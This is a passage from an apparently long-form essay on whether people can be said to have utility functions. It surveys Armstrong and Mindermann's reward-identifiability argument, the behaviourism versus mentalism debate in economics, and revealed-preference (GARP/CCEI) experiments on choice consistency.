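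Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching can't help. Even then, any reward function can explain Nadia's behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces her actual policy. For example, she could hate cake, or care only about the number of stars, and still eat a slice every night.

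Most of these explanations are absurd, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that explain Nadia can be run to produce her policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations come close to this limit:

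- A reward function that is zero everywhere, with a planner that produces her policy regardless.
- A reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The same rewards with a minus sign in front, and a planner that takes the action with the lowest reward.

Each needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy. The one that rewards whatever she does is the same as the forum commenter's recipe. Someone in that forum argument expected a preference for simple functions to keep such recipes from dominating, and someone else asked how they could know. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument supports that doubt, at least if the function has to reproduce the behaviour exactly.

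A sensible explanation of a person is probably longer. It has to include what they want, what kinds of mistakes they make, and how large each mistake is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would contain many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this information isn't contained in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which of their own choices were rational. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

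Using simplicity to choose an explanation has another problem, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose we found the right explanation of Nadia, with her true wants and weaknesses. We could then flip the sign of every reward and add a planner that flips the signs back. In this second explanation, Nadia wants the opposite of everything she wants in the first and is terrible at getting it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second is only slightly longer.

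The length of a program depends on the programming language, so one could resist the argument by designing a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but that would just move the preference for that explanation into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three explanations in the list, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect mixtures of them to survive.

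All the explanations predict the same behaviour, so the as-if reading still holds. For some purposes, predicting behaviour is enough. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that if two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, we can use either, regardless of which is more probable. But a friend who wants to help Nadia has to decide whether to bring her a cake or take the cake away, and even a perfect prediction of what she will eat doesn't show which would help her.

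### What it takes to tell the explanations apart

In practice we don't know Nadia's whole policy, but we could learn a lot from some observations. At nine in the morning, we could offer to lock the cake in a box until midnight if she pays a euro. A cake-lover would refuse, but a weak-willed dieter might well accept, since the cake is still twelve hours away. If she has no preference and eats whatever is on the counter, she also has no reason to pay. To distinguish her from the cake-lover, we could move the cake to the cellar and leave fruit on the counter. The cake-lover would go down and get the cake.

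The dieter's change of mind fits a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose she divides the value of a future reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Eating the cake at nine in the evening is worth 6 at that moment, and skipping it brings a benefit worth 50 ten days later. At nine in the morning, the cake is half a day away and worth 6/1.5, or 4, while the benefit is worth 50/11.5, or about 4.3, so she prefers to skip the cake. At nine in the evening, the cake is worth 6 and the benefit 50/11, or about 4.5, so she eats it. With exponential discounting, in which value shrinks by the same proportion for each day of delay, she would prefer the same option at both times.

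An analyst who watched only Nadia's evenings and assumed exponential discounting could easily conclude that she wants the cake more. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls the discount function one of the most important parts of any model of how people choose, and notes that researchers think hyperbolic discounting fits humans better than exponential discounting. The analyst might not notice the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of someone's decisions still yields a well-defined reward function, though it may not be that person's own.

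Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still partly applies to the locked box. If Nadia pays for the lock, someone defending the cake-lover explanation could answer that she loves cake and also enjoys paying for locks in the morning. We reject this because we expect people to be more or less the same in the morning as at night, and we regard temptation as a common human failing. Armstrong and Mindermann call such expectations normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about who is being irrational and could not have learned this from observed behaviour alone. I think some of these assumptions are far safer than others, and almost any account of another person's mind relies on a few.

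*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how much the rewards we infer from people's choices depend on what we assume about how they choose. It considers people who choose between two options, don't always pay attention to the rewards, and may have a default that pulls them towards one option regardless. Suppose Nadia takes fruit instead of cake one night in ten. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour of cake, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. In the model, this number equals her attention multiplied by how much more rewarding cake is than fruit, plus the default's pull towards cake. If she pays full attention (set at 1) and has no default, cake must be worth 2.2 more to her than fruit. If she pays full attention but the default pulls her towards cake with a strength of 3.2, fruit must be worth 1 more than cake. If she pays no attention, a default of 2.2 explains her choices and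 the rewards could be anything.

Observing more nights of the same kind would only let us measure the 2.2 more precisely. If we assume there is no default, we can infer that she values cake more, but not by how much, because a small difference with close attention looks the same as a large difference with little attention.

It is also hard to learn the preferences of someone who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we know only that a person's choices improve until their average loss from mistakes falls to zero, we can infer their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they value the other actions. We can learn more if the mistakes follow a known pattern in which worse mistakes are rarer. But a person would need to know precisely how much each action is worth to make mistakes in exactly this pattern,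 which is an odd assumption about someone who is still learning.

Sometimes the assumptions are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then infer the players' beliefs about their chances from their serves. Nobody can fix Nadia's rewards in advance like this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that we will realistically never eliminate all ambiguity and error from our models of people, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

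Another option is to look at how the person reaches the decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and there are two possible explanations. She may want the money and expect to win, because she judges Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, because she judges his hand by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or when it is low. Even then, we would have to be sure that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that. A human brain has no labels, so we would first have to find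 out which of Alice's brain states represent the cards, the money and Bob.

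## Whether utility describes a mental state or a pattern of choice

To search Alice's brain for her preferences, we would have to assume they are there, which many economists don't. For them, "Alice wants the money" is shorthand for what she does at the card table, and her utility function summarises many such choices. Philosophers call this view behaviourism. The opposing view, mentalism, is that preferences and utilities are real mental states that help to cause choices.

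### Economics without minds

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended as-if models with the example of an expert billiard player. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* quotes his claim that we could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the complicated formulas for the paths of the balls and can estimate the angles by eye. The player needn't know any formulas. Friedman trusted the assumption because a player must be able to get much the same results, one way or another, to be an expert.

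An essay in Evonomics objects that this is circular and tells us nothing about billiard players. The objection is partly fair. The formulas make predictions that could fail, but we expect them to succeed because we only call people experts after they have won a lot of games. Grocery shoppers aren't selected this way, since someone whose purchases fit no utility function can go on shopping for the rest of their life.

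Friedman would have judged the claim that shoppers maximise utility by its predictions. Bad predictions would count against it, but a discovery about shoppers' thoughts would not. Part of testing a theory is finding out where it holds. For example, the formula for a fall in a vacuum is nearly right for a ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a stricter view in "The Case for Mindless Economics", which they circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. They hold that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices. According to Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, they treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms.

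Suppose Ravi takes 40 euros for certain over an even chance of 100 euros or nothing. An economist calls him risk-averse because he has turned down a gamble worth 50 euros on average. Pesendorfer, in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, contrasts this definition with a statement by three advocates of brain research, who trace much risk-averse behaviour to fear and to the amygdala, a brain structure. If a scan showed that Ravi felt no fear, he would still be risk-averse in the economist's sense. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that no physiological examination could measure a person's risk aversion.

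Pesendorfer doesn't mind economists getting ideas from psychology, as Noahpinion points out. He admires a 1979 paper by the economist David Kreps about people who like to keep their options open. For example, someone waiting for a lottery result may want to be free to buy an expensive car if she wins and to buy nothing if she doesn't. Kreps expressed this wish as a choice between menus, in which she prefers having both options to having only one.

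Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare what they get with what they expected to get, and feel any shortfall as a loss. A person can then settle on an option only if she wouldn't rather switch once she expects it. Pesendorfer reports that this theory allows exactly the same choices as a plainer one, in which people have a preference between any two options, but those preferences may be circular. Gul and Pesendorfer judge a theory only by the choices it allows, so for them the feeling of loss adds nothing to the theory's content. Kőszegi and Rabin consider the two theories different because they think people really have the feeling.

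The best case for ignoring the mind is practical. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, considers an economist who wants to know how a sales tax affects spending. If two accounts of the brain imply the same relation between taxes and purchases, the economist doesn't need to choose between them, and if they imply different relations, data on purchases could in principle show which is right. But Bernheim adds that the necessary data are sometimes missing, as with a tax that no government has tried, and knowing how people decide might then help.

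A more basic problem is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example from Guala's *Preferences*, Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and goes to Bella Napoli only because he thinks Vesuvio is closed. We could tell their preferences apart by finding out what each believes, but beliefs are the sort of mental state that behaviourists wanted to do without. And to work out Tony's beliefs from his behaviour, we would already need to know which pizzeria he prefers.

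In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts that behaviourists should describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Tony is choosing between Bella Napoli and a locked door. This makes beliefs part of the theory, but preferences are still patterns of choice.

Economists also use preferences that nobody could act on. In game theory, a player has preferences between outcomes that depend on what other people do. Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation includes preferences between situations the person can't choose, as Moscati notes in reviewing their critics. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that standard economics has content no choice procedure could reveal, and that it already uses evidence other than choices.

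Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that they are only saying what economics is about, and no finding can refute a definition. Their claim that evidence about minds is useless for testing theories of choice is easier to challenge. That claim would be hard to maintain if people's stated reasons or brain scans helped us predict their later choices better than we could from their past choices alone.

Don Ross defends them in a different way, by taking "choice" to mean the supply and demand of whole markets. This makes their position more plausible, but markets are a poor guide to individuals. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand would fall when prices rise even if everyone chose at random. Suppose each of a thousand people has ten euros and spends a random share of it on sweets and the rest on fruit. If sweets are one euro each, they buy an average of five each, and at two euros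 they buy two and a half. Demand falls as the textbooks predict, even though none of them has a preference between sweets and fruit.

### Whether preferences are like electrons

Psychologists and linguists mostly gave up behaviourism after the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959. One reason was that children learning to talk hardly ever make certain kinds of grammatical mistake, which is hard to explain if they learn by trial and error alone. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue that economists should give up behaviourism too.

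They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. The available evidence also changes as instruments improve, so economists needn't restrict themselves to choices even if choices were once their only evidence. And something can exist even if we can't observe it directly. Physicists, for example, detect electrons through traces such as the trails of droplets they leave in a cloud chamber.

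Dietrich and List's main argument starts from ordinary scientific practice. If the best theories in a field can't be true unless a certain thing exists, scientists provisionally accept that it exists, unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theories. The best theories of economic choice all contain something that plays the part of preferences or beliefs. So if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that these are real. Dietrich and List then argue that preferences and beliefs are mental because they motivate a person's actions, which is typical of mental states.

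This argument is appealing partly because it makes sense of cases that choices alone leave unresolved. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home politely takes the medium one from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large one is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices, because he first takes the medium apple over the small one and then does the reverse. He may rank each apple together with the selection it comes from, or he may want a big apple but follow a rule against taking the biggest. Both explanations can fit everything he does at the table, but Dietrich and List expect them to differ in what he would truthfully say about his reasons, and perhaps in what he would do elsewhere.

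This is a good reason to think there can be a fact about what moves the guest. It doesn't show that the fact involves a utility function, since one of the two explanations has him following a rule. Moscati makes this point against the argument as a whole, because some respectable theories of choice contain no preferences, only simple rules, or heuristics. If we should believe in whatever our best theory contains, we first have to know which theory is best, and the argument doesn't establish that.

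The comparison with electrons also makes preferences seem better supported than they are. Physicists believe in electrons because experiments as different as bending cathode rays and suspending charged drops of oil fit a single account of the electron's charge and mass, not just because one successful theory mentions them. Utility would need similar agreement between, say, people's gambles, their ratings and their brain activity. On the measurable-quantity reading, that agreement exists.

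Dietrich and List could accept much of this. They say that only research can show whether the best explanation of behaviour involves maximising anything. If a theory built from heuristics predicted people's choices better without referring to preferences, their argument would give us a reason to believe in the heuristics.

Dietrich and List also reject the idea that a mentalist has to look for preferences in the brain. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we expect it to go there. A neural explanation would be far longer, and we would have little idea how to adjust it for the new smell. The physical explanation need not be the best one, even if physical facts determine everything the cat does. Dietrich and List think Gul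 and Pesendorfer overlooked this and argued for a "brainless" economics while believing they had argued for a "mindless" one.

Dietrich and List allow brain data to help decide between theories. But their mentalism is weaker than the encoded reading, because it doesn't require anything in Alice to represent how much each option is worth to her. She only needs some state that motivates her like a preference, and that state could be spread across her brain in such a complicated way that nobody could ever identify it from a recording.

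In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2015) also prefers mentalism for describing people, but he thinks we need behaviourism when we use the theory to say how people ought to choose.

### Dispositions, useful fictions and interpretations

Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions, rather than choices or mental states. A disposition is like the fragility of a glass, which is real even if nobody drops it. For example, Tony is disposed to go to Pizza Vesuvio if he believes it is open. Different things can produce the same disposition, just as different kinds of force can push an object in the same way.

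A committee shows why this distinction matters. Suppose one member ranks cake above tart above fruit salad, another ranks tart above fruit salad above cake, and a third ranks fruit salad above cake above tart. By two votes to one, the committee prefers cake to tart, tart to fruit salad, and fruit salad to cake. Its preferences are circular even though no member's are. A single person might make the same circular choices because she notices large differences in price but not small ones. Her pattern of choice would match the committee's, but only hers would come from one person's psychology.

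One might object that this explains very little, like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to make people sleepy. Guala replies, in Moscati's summary, that knowing which circumstances lead to which choices is informative even if we don't know the mechanism. That seems right, but it makes the view less of an alternative for humans, because Guala accepts that the mechanism in individual people is mainly psychological and leaves it to psychologists to identify. Tony's disposition might come from stored values or from a habit. The view would be hard to defend if people had no stable dispositions, for example if harmless changes in wording kept reversing their choices while their beliefs stayed the same.

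Moscati's as-if view covers all the current models of choice, not only expected utility theory and prospect theory. His main reason is that the calculations are too demanding for people to perform, even unconsciously. To value a gamble with several possible gains under cumulative prospect theory, the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, a person would have to put the gains in order, adjust the chance of winning at least each amount, subtract neighbouring results, and use the differences to weight the gains. Moscati extends the criticism to models made of heuristics. If he is right, a heuristic model that fits people's choices doesn't show that they lack utility functions, because the heuristic may be as fictional as the utilities.

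Moscati would keep psychological concepts because he thinks they are useful in explanations, but he doesn't think that using them commits us to their existence. He suggests calling this view "as-if mentalism". The weak point is the claim about unconscious calculation. People judge distances and catch balls without being able to do the mathematics on paper, so we can't tell what a brain can compute by asking what seems difficult. If researchers tracked people's attention or brain activity during a choice and found a model's steps occurring in the right order, that model would no longer be merely as-if. Moscati allows for this, since he offers his view only as an account of current decision theory.

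Interpretivists say that having certain beliefs and desires just is being someone who is best interpreted as having them, so beliefs and desires need not be either hidden causes or fictions. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes and desires. We should look for the interpretation that makes the most sense of him, one that gives him good reasons for what he does and beliefs and desires that a person with his life history might reasonably have. In a passage Thoma quotes, Lewis regarded decision theory as a tidy version of the common sense we use to interpret people this way.

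Interpretivists have an answer to the puzzle about Nadia and her nightly cake. They agree with Armstrong and Mindermann that we need assumptions about people to rule out that she secretly hates it, but they think those assumptions are part of what we mean by wanting something. They would reject the interpretation that she hates cake because it makes her behavior absurd for no reason.

The answer is less clear if two sensible interpretations, such as Nadia the cake-lover and Nadia the weak-willed dieter, fit equally well. If no fact about her favoured either one, an interpretivist would have to say that there is no answer to which is correct. Some people will find that hard to believe about their own desires. Interpretivists who look only at behaviour have another difficulty, because they would have to deny that Sherlock Holmes could acquire Moriarty's desires and still act like Holmes. Lewis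 can avoid this because his physical facts include what happens in Karl's brain.

For interpretivists, a person has a utility function if the best interpretation of that person includes one. This is stricter than the as-if reading, because an arbitrary function that fits the person's behaviour isn't enough. It is still less demanding than the encoded reading, since no single part of the brain has to hold the numbers. If no set of stable desires made better sense of someone's conduct than a list of habits did, that would be evidence against a utility function, whether it was true of one person or a great many.

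### Thoma's argument from coffee and tea

Mentalists usually say that behaviourism can't explain why people act. "Alice chose the money because she preferred it" isn't much of an explanation if preferring the money just means choosing it. Mentalists want everyday explanations in terms of what people want and believe, which philosophers call folk psychology. Thoma wants such explanations too, but argues that this is no reason to be a mentalist about the preferences in decision theory.

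She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, when both are in the house. Her flatmate can easily explain the switch. She prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and thought tea would make her less nervous. The wants in this explanation are general, for the taste of coffee and for calm.

If a woman chooses coffee on one day and tea on another, a decision theorist who describes her options only as "coffee" and "tea" has to say that she preferred each to the other. She isn't indifferent either, because on each day she would have stuck to her choice even if she had to look for the packet. To make her choices consistent, the theorist has to describe the options in much more detail, including whether she has a meeting, whether she is late, whether the milk is running out, whether the coffee is any good, and whether she wants to impress a tea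 drinker who is present. Five such yes-or-no questions give 32 kinds of morning, and with two drinks there are 64 outcomes. The utility function assigns a number to each of these outcomes, but not to coffee in general.

So if preferences are mental states, they must be attitudes to these long descriptions. Thoma argues that such attitudes would explain hardly anything. Suppose a child swaps one mythical-creature card for another, and we ask why. "Because I preferred it" wouldn't tell us whether the new card is prettier, completes a set, or wins a later game. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card wouldn't help, because we still couldn't tell which features the child liked and which the child merely put up with.

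A pattern of preferences can help us discover the general wants behind them. If Thoma takes the drink with less caffeine whenever she has a meeting, we can guess that she wants to stay calm. But we can make the same guess from her choices, without supposing that she has an attitude to each of the 64 outcomes. A mentalist might say that preferences are a safer basis for the guess than choices. Thoma replies that preferences and choices differ only when someone acts against their own preference, and then the preference doesn't explain what they did.

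She also doubts that people normally have such detailed attitudes. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep, thinks of coffee and makes some. She hasn't formed a view about coffee on a day with no meeting, plenty of milk and nobody to impress. Yet her choices may be perfectly consistent over the year, because she would have stopped to think if there had been a meeting. In decision field theory, too, a person may decide without forming an overall judgment of any option.

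Thoma argues that people can learn, or evolve, habits that keep them out of trouble without weighing anything consciously. This is her answer to the objection that a person's consistency might look like luck unless she were weighing everything up unconsciously. Thoma doesn't deny that something we could call unconscious weighing goes on, but it could lead directly to a choice, and we gain nothing by adding a preference as a step in between.

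A person also doesn't need a preference between whole outcomes to choose rationally. For example, a woman making coffee may know that she will leave the house five minutes later than if she had made tea, even though the delay is not part of her aim. She still acts for a reason, and coffee may well serve her desires best overall. Forming an attitude to the whole outcome would take time and might make the choice worse. Thoma cites evidence that people are often more satisfied with decisions they made without going through their reasons.

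Utilities have the same problems, because decision-theoretic models attach them to the same long descriptions. This is a difficulty for philosophers who think that utilities measure how strongly a person desires things and don't just summarise preferences. Thoma doesn't rule out, though, that people have stronger and weaker desires for simpler things, such as the taste of coffee.

The argument counts strongly against one version of the encoded reading, in which Thoma has a stored value for each of the 64 outcomes and looks up the relevant two every morning. Her consistent choices give us no reason to think such a list exists. But her brain might store values for a few features, such as taste and calm, and add them up when she has to choose. If coffee scores 5 for taste and −4 for nerves before a meeting, and tea scores 3 for taste and 0 for nerves, coffee wins on ordinary mornings by 5 to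 3 and loses before meetings by 3 to 1. The totals would be values of whole outcomes, even if they lasted only half a second and she was never aware of them.

Alternatively, the thought of the meeting might block the impulse to make coffee without her brain adding anything up. Both mechanisms produce the same choices, which is why Thoma considers the totals unnecessary. I don't think that settles it, because we might want to explain more than choices. If researchers found a signal that followed the total for each drink, and changing the signal changed what she drank, the totals would help explain how she chooses. Moscati makes a related complaint about Thoma's wider defence of behaviourism. He agrees that ignoring psychological processes has benefits, but says she doesn't consider the drawbacks. She does grant that those processes may be worth examining where people systematically violate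 the theory.

Her own reading also has a condition, which is that people's choices must be consistent once we have described everything that matters to them. If people still contradict themselves when nothing they care about has changed, no utility function describes the pattern of their choices, whatever is going on in their minds.

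## Experiments on whether one ranking fits a person's choices

Economists can check whether someone's purchases contradict each other without knowing anything about the person's mind. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they say she has revealed a preference for the first. Her purchases at different prices may reveal preferences that don't fit any single ranking.

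Suppose Omar has 10 euros a week for fruit. One week apples cost 1 euro a kilo and pears cost 2, and he buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. The next week the prices swap, and he buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. He spends all 10 euros each week, but the other week's basket would have cost him only 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 euros. Both times he turns down a basket he could have bought with 2 euros left for more fruit.

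GARP forbids this, along with longer contradictions. Suppose Omar has revealed a preference for basket A over basket B, directly or through a chain of other baskets. GARP then forbids him from buying B when A is strictly cheaper.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains it, meaning that no basket the person could afford had a higher utility than the one they bought. The function must also give higher numbers to baskets with more in them. Otherwise, a function that gave every basket the same number would explain any purchases, just as a reward of zero fitted everything Nadia did.

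Afriat's theorem turns the search for a utility function into arithmetic. We need a utility U for each basket, and a positive number λ for the value of an extra euro at the time of each purchase, such that for any two purchases i and j

U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j × (cost of basket i at j's prices − cost of basket j at j's prices).

In Omar's case the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. Each basket would therefore need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

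Omar's contradiction involves only two baskets. With two goods, every violation of GARP includes a pair like this, but with three goods a longer circle can appear without one. Suppose Maya spends 3 euros a day on dessert. On Monday cake costs 3 euros, tart 2 and fruit salad 4, and she buys cake. On Tuesday tart costs 3, fruit salad 2 and cake 4, and she buys tart. On Wednesday fruit salad costs 3, cake 2 and tart 4, and she buys fruit salad. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank cake above tart, tart above fruit salad, and fruit salad above cake. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses budgets with three goods to distinguish the two kinds of failure, treating a conflict like Omar's as a failure of completeness and a circle like Maya's as a failure of transitivity.

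A shopper who makes one small mistake fails GARP, just like one who buys at random, so researchers usually report how close the purchases come to passing. The most common score is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To compute it, we count a basket as turned down only if it cost no more than a certain fraction of what the person spent, and find the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. For Omar this is 0.8, since each basket he turned down cost 8 euros out of 10. A score of 1 means the purchases pass GARP. A score of 0.95 means there is a utility function that ranks each basket the person chose at least as high as any they could have bought with 5% less money.

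GARP is a much weaker condition than expected utility theory. Echenique, Imai and Saito found that many people's choices fit some utility function but not an expected utility function.

### Dutch adults and two accounts

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts. The exchange rate changed from round to round, so one point in one account might trade for two in the other. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that counted, and at the end each participant was paid for one round.

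The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's contradictions. An earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger people, and people with less education or lower incomes scored about 3 points lower than people with more of either.

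Some high scores came from strange behaviour. A person who always puts every point in the first account gets a perfect score, because the choices fit a utility function that counts only the points in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so nobody had a reason to prefer the first. Whenever each point in the first account meant giving up more than one point in the second, the person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by using the second. Such choices violate dominance, the rule that one should not choose a gamble when another is better regardless of how one feels about risk. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants almost always put every point in the same account, but others broke the rule in less extreme ways.

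To measure this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Omar's baskets show why this works. If a point costs 1 in the first account and 2 in the second, someone who puts 2 points in the first and 4 in the second spends 10 on an even chance of 2 or 4 points. Putting 4 in the first and 2 in the second would have bought the same gamble for 8. The mirror image of the first choice is Omar's second purchase, so adding it brings the CCEI down to 0.8. When the real and mirrored choices were scored together, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding mirrored choices can never raise the score, but a fall this large means that many participants spent noticeably more than they needed to for the gambles they chose.

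Choi and colleagues also warn that people may cope with a difficult task by adopting a simple rule, which can make their choices consistent without reflecting their true preferences. For example, someone who always splits the points equally between the two accounts satisfies GARP and dominance. An economist would infer extreme risk aversion, because equal amounts remove all uncertainty, but the person may just have found equal splits easy. Because consistent choosers are as much "as-if" followers of a decision rule as "as-if" maximisers of utility, as Halevy and Mayraz point out, a high consistency score is poor evidence for stored values.

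The consistency scores seem to reflect something that matters outside the experiment. Choi and colleagues found that households had 15 to 19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person who managed their finances, after adjusting for income, education and other differences. Perhaps people who choose consistently make better financial decisions. They might also be more careful or better with numbers, but we couldn't infer from either trait whether one utility function covers the rest of their lives.

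### The same shoppers in a supermarket

A person with one stable ranking of everything should choose consistently both in a shop and in an experiment. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared consistency in the two settings for 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They grouped two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases by month, and they invited the same customers to divide tokens between two accounts in 22 rounds.

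The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the correlation between customers' scores in the two settings was close to zero, and it remained close to zero when Chen and colleagues used three other measures of inconsistency instead. Someone who chose very consistently in the experiment was no more likely than anyone else to do so while shopping.

Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets, shuffled the person's spending shares among them up to 10,000 times, and calculated the CCEI of each shuffled version. They classed people as approximate utility maximisers if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than their real choices. By this test, 77% of the customers approximately maximised utility in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket, despite the similar average scores. A shopper who spends roughly 60% of her money on meat every month,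 whatever the prices, will get a high CCEI, but so will most shuffled versions of her purchases. We therefore can't learn much from her score about whether she responds to prices.

Some of the inconsistency in the supermarket purchases may come from how the researchers had to group them. A month's "meat" can include cheap pork one month and expensive beef the next, and no shopper faced their average price. Tastes also change with the seasons. Chen and colleagues found that customers favoured vegetables in spring, so a spring purchase and an autumn purchase can conflict even if the customer is consistent within each season.

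In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided tokens between accounts, shared money with a stranger, and chose between ham and tomatoes. People who were more consistent in one task tended to be more consistent in the others, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.41. Chen and colleagues suspect that shared habits explain part of this. About a quarter of participants chose near the middle of the range when the two prices were similar, and those who did this with the accounts were more than twice as likely as the rest to do it when sharing money. The tasks looked alike on the screen, so people could use the same rule in two tasks without having a single ranking that covered both.

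The lack of correlation between experiment and supermarket is harder to interpret because the scores are unstable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants, including the Dutch data. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. By a common standard, 0.75 is good. The CCEI's reliability was between 0.18 and 0.63 when participants repeated a task or when the researchers compared two halves of their choices. After five months, it was 0.51.

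Careless mistakes don't seem to explain the low reliability. When Nitsch and colleagues let participants revise some of their choices, neither consistency nor reliability improved. The more likely reason is that most people scored high, so their scores differed little. The group's average score predicted a participant's next score about twice as well as the participant's own earlier score did.

That makes it hard to rank people by rationality, but it also gives utility theory some support, as Nitsch and colleagues acknowledge, because it suggests that some utility function comes close to describing most people's choices in these experiments. It also weakens the comparison between experimental and supermarket scores. Shoppers' scores in different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. If we treat 0.15 as the reliability of the supermarket scores and 0.5 as that of the experimental ones, even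 a perfect relationship between the underlying traits would produce a correlation of only about 0.27. Chen and colleagues would probably have detected a correlation that large among 1,055 people, but they could have missed a weaker one.

### How much a pass is worth

Omar could have passed GARP even by choosing at random. He contradicts himself only if he spends more than two thirds of his money on the more expensive fruit in both weeks. If he picked his spending shares at random, he would spend that much on it one time in three in any given week, and one time in nine in both weeks. He would therefore pass 8 times out of 9.

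In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) proved that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible behaviour that passes GARP approaches one exponentially as the number of goods grows. The test therefore becomes easier to pass with more goods, even though the shopper has more to compare.

An example with 20 goods shows why. Ten of them cost 1 euro in the first week and 2 in the second, and the other ten do the reverse. Omar still contradicts himself only if he spends more than two thirds of his money on the more expensive goods in both weeks. But if he divides his 10 euros among the 20 goods at random, with every division equally likely, he will usually spend about half on the more expensive ones. He spends more than two thirds on them about 6.5% of the time in any one week, and only 0.4% of the time in both. Random choices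 therefore pass the test 99.6% of the time, up from 89% with two goods. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing coins, where a long series nearly always comes out close to half heads because there are many more ways to get a balanced result than a lopsided one.

Their theorem covers any fixed number of purchases. With K goods, the share of behaviour that passes is at least

1 − Ce^(−cK),

where C depends on the number of purchases and c on how prices vary. The proof needs two assumptions. As we add goods, the ratio between a good's prices on different occasions must stay within fixed limits, and relative prices must keep varying enough that the budgets don't become nearly alike. The theorem describes what happens eventually, so a single extra good need not make the test easier. If we offered Omar bananas at the same price both weeks, a random Omar would still pass 8 times out of 9.

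The effect is large for ordinary numbers of goods. Crawford and Tian ran simulations with prices that varied about as much as grocery prices did for 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases, more than 90% of possible behaviour passed once there were nine goods. Even with 50 purchases, the figure reached 95% at 20 goods. Choosing the budgets more carefully helped somewhat, but about 60% of possible behaviour would still have passed if Choi and colleagues had used their method of drawing 25 budgets with 20 goods instead of two accounts.

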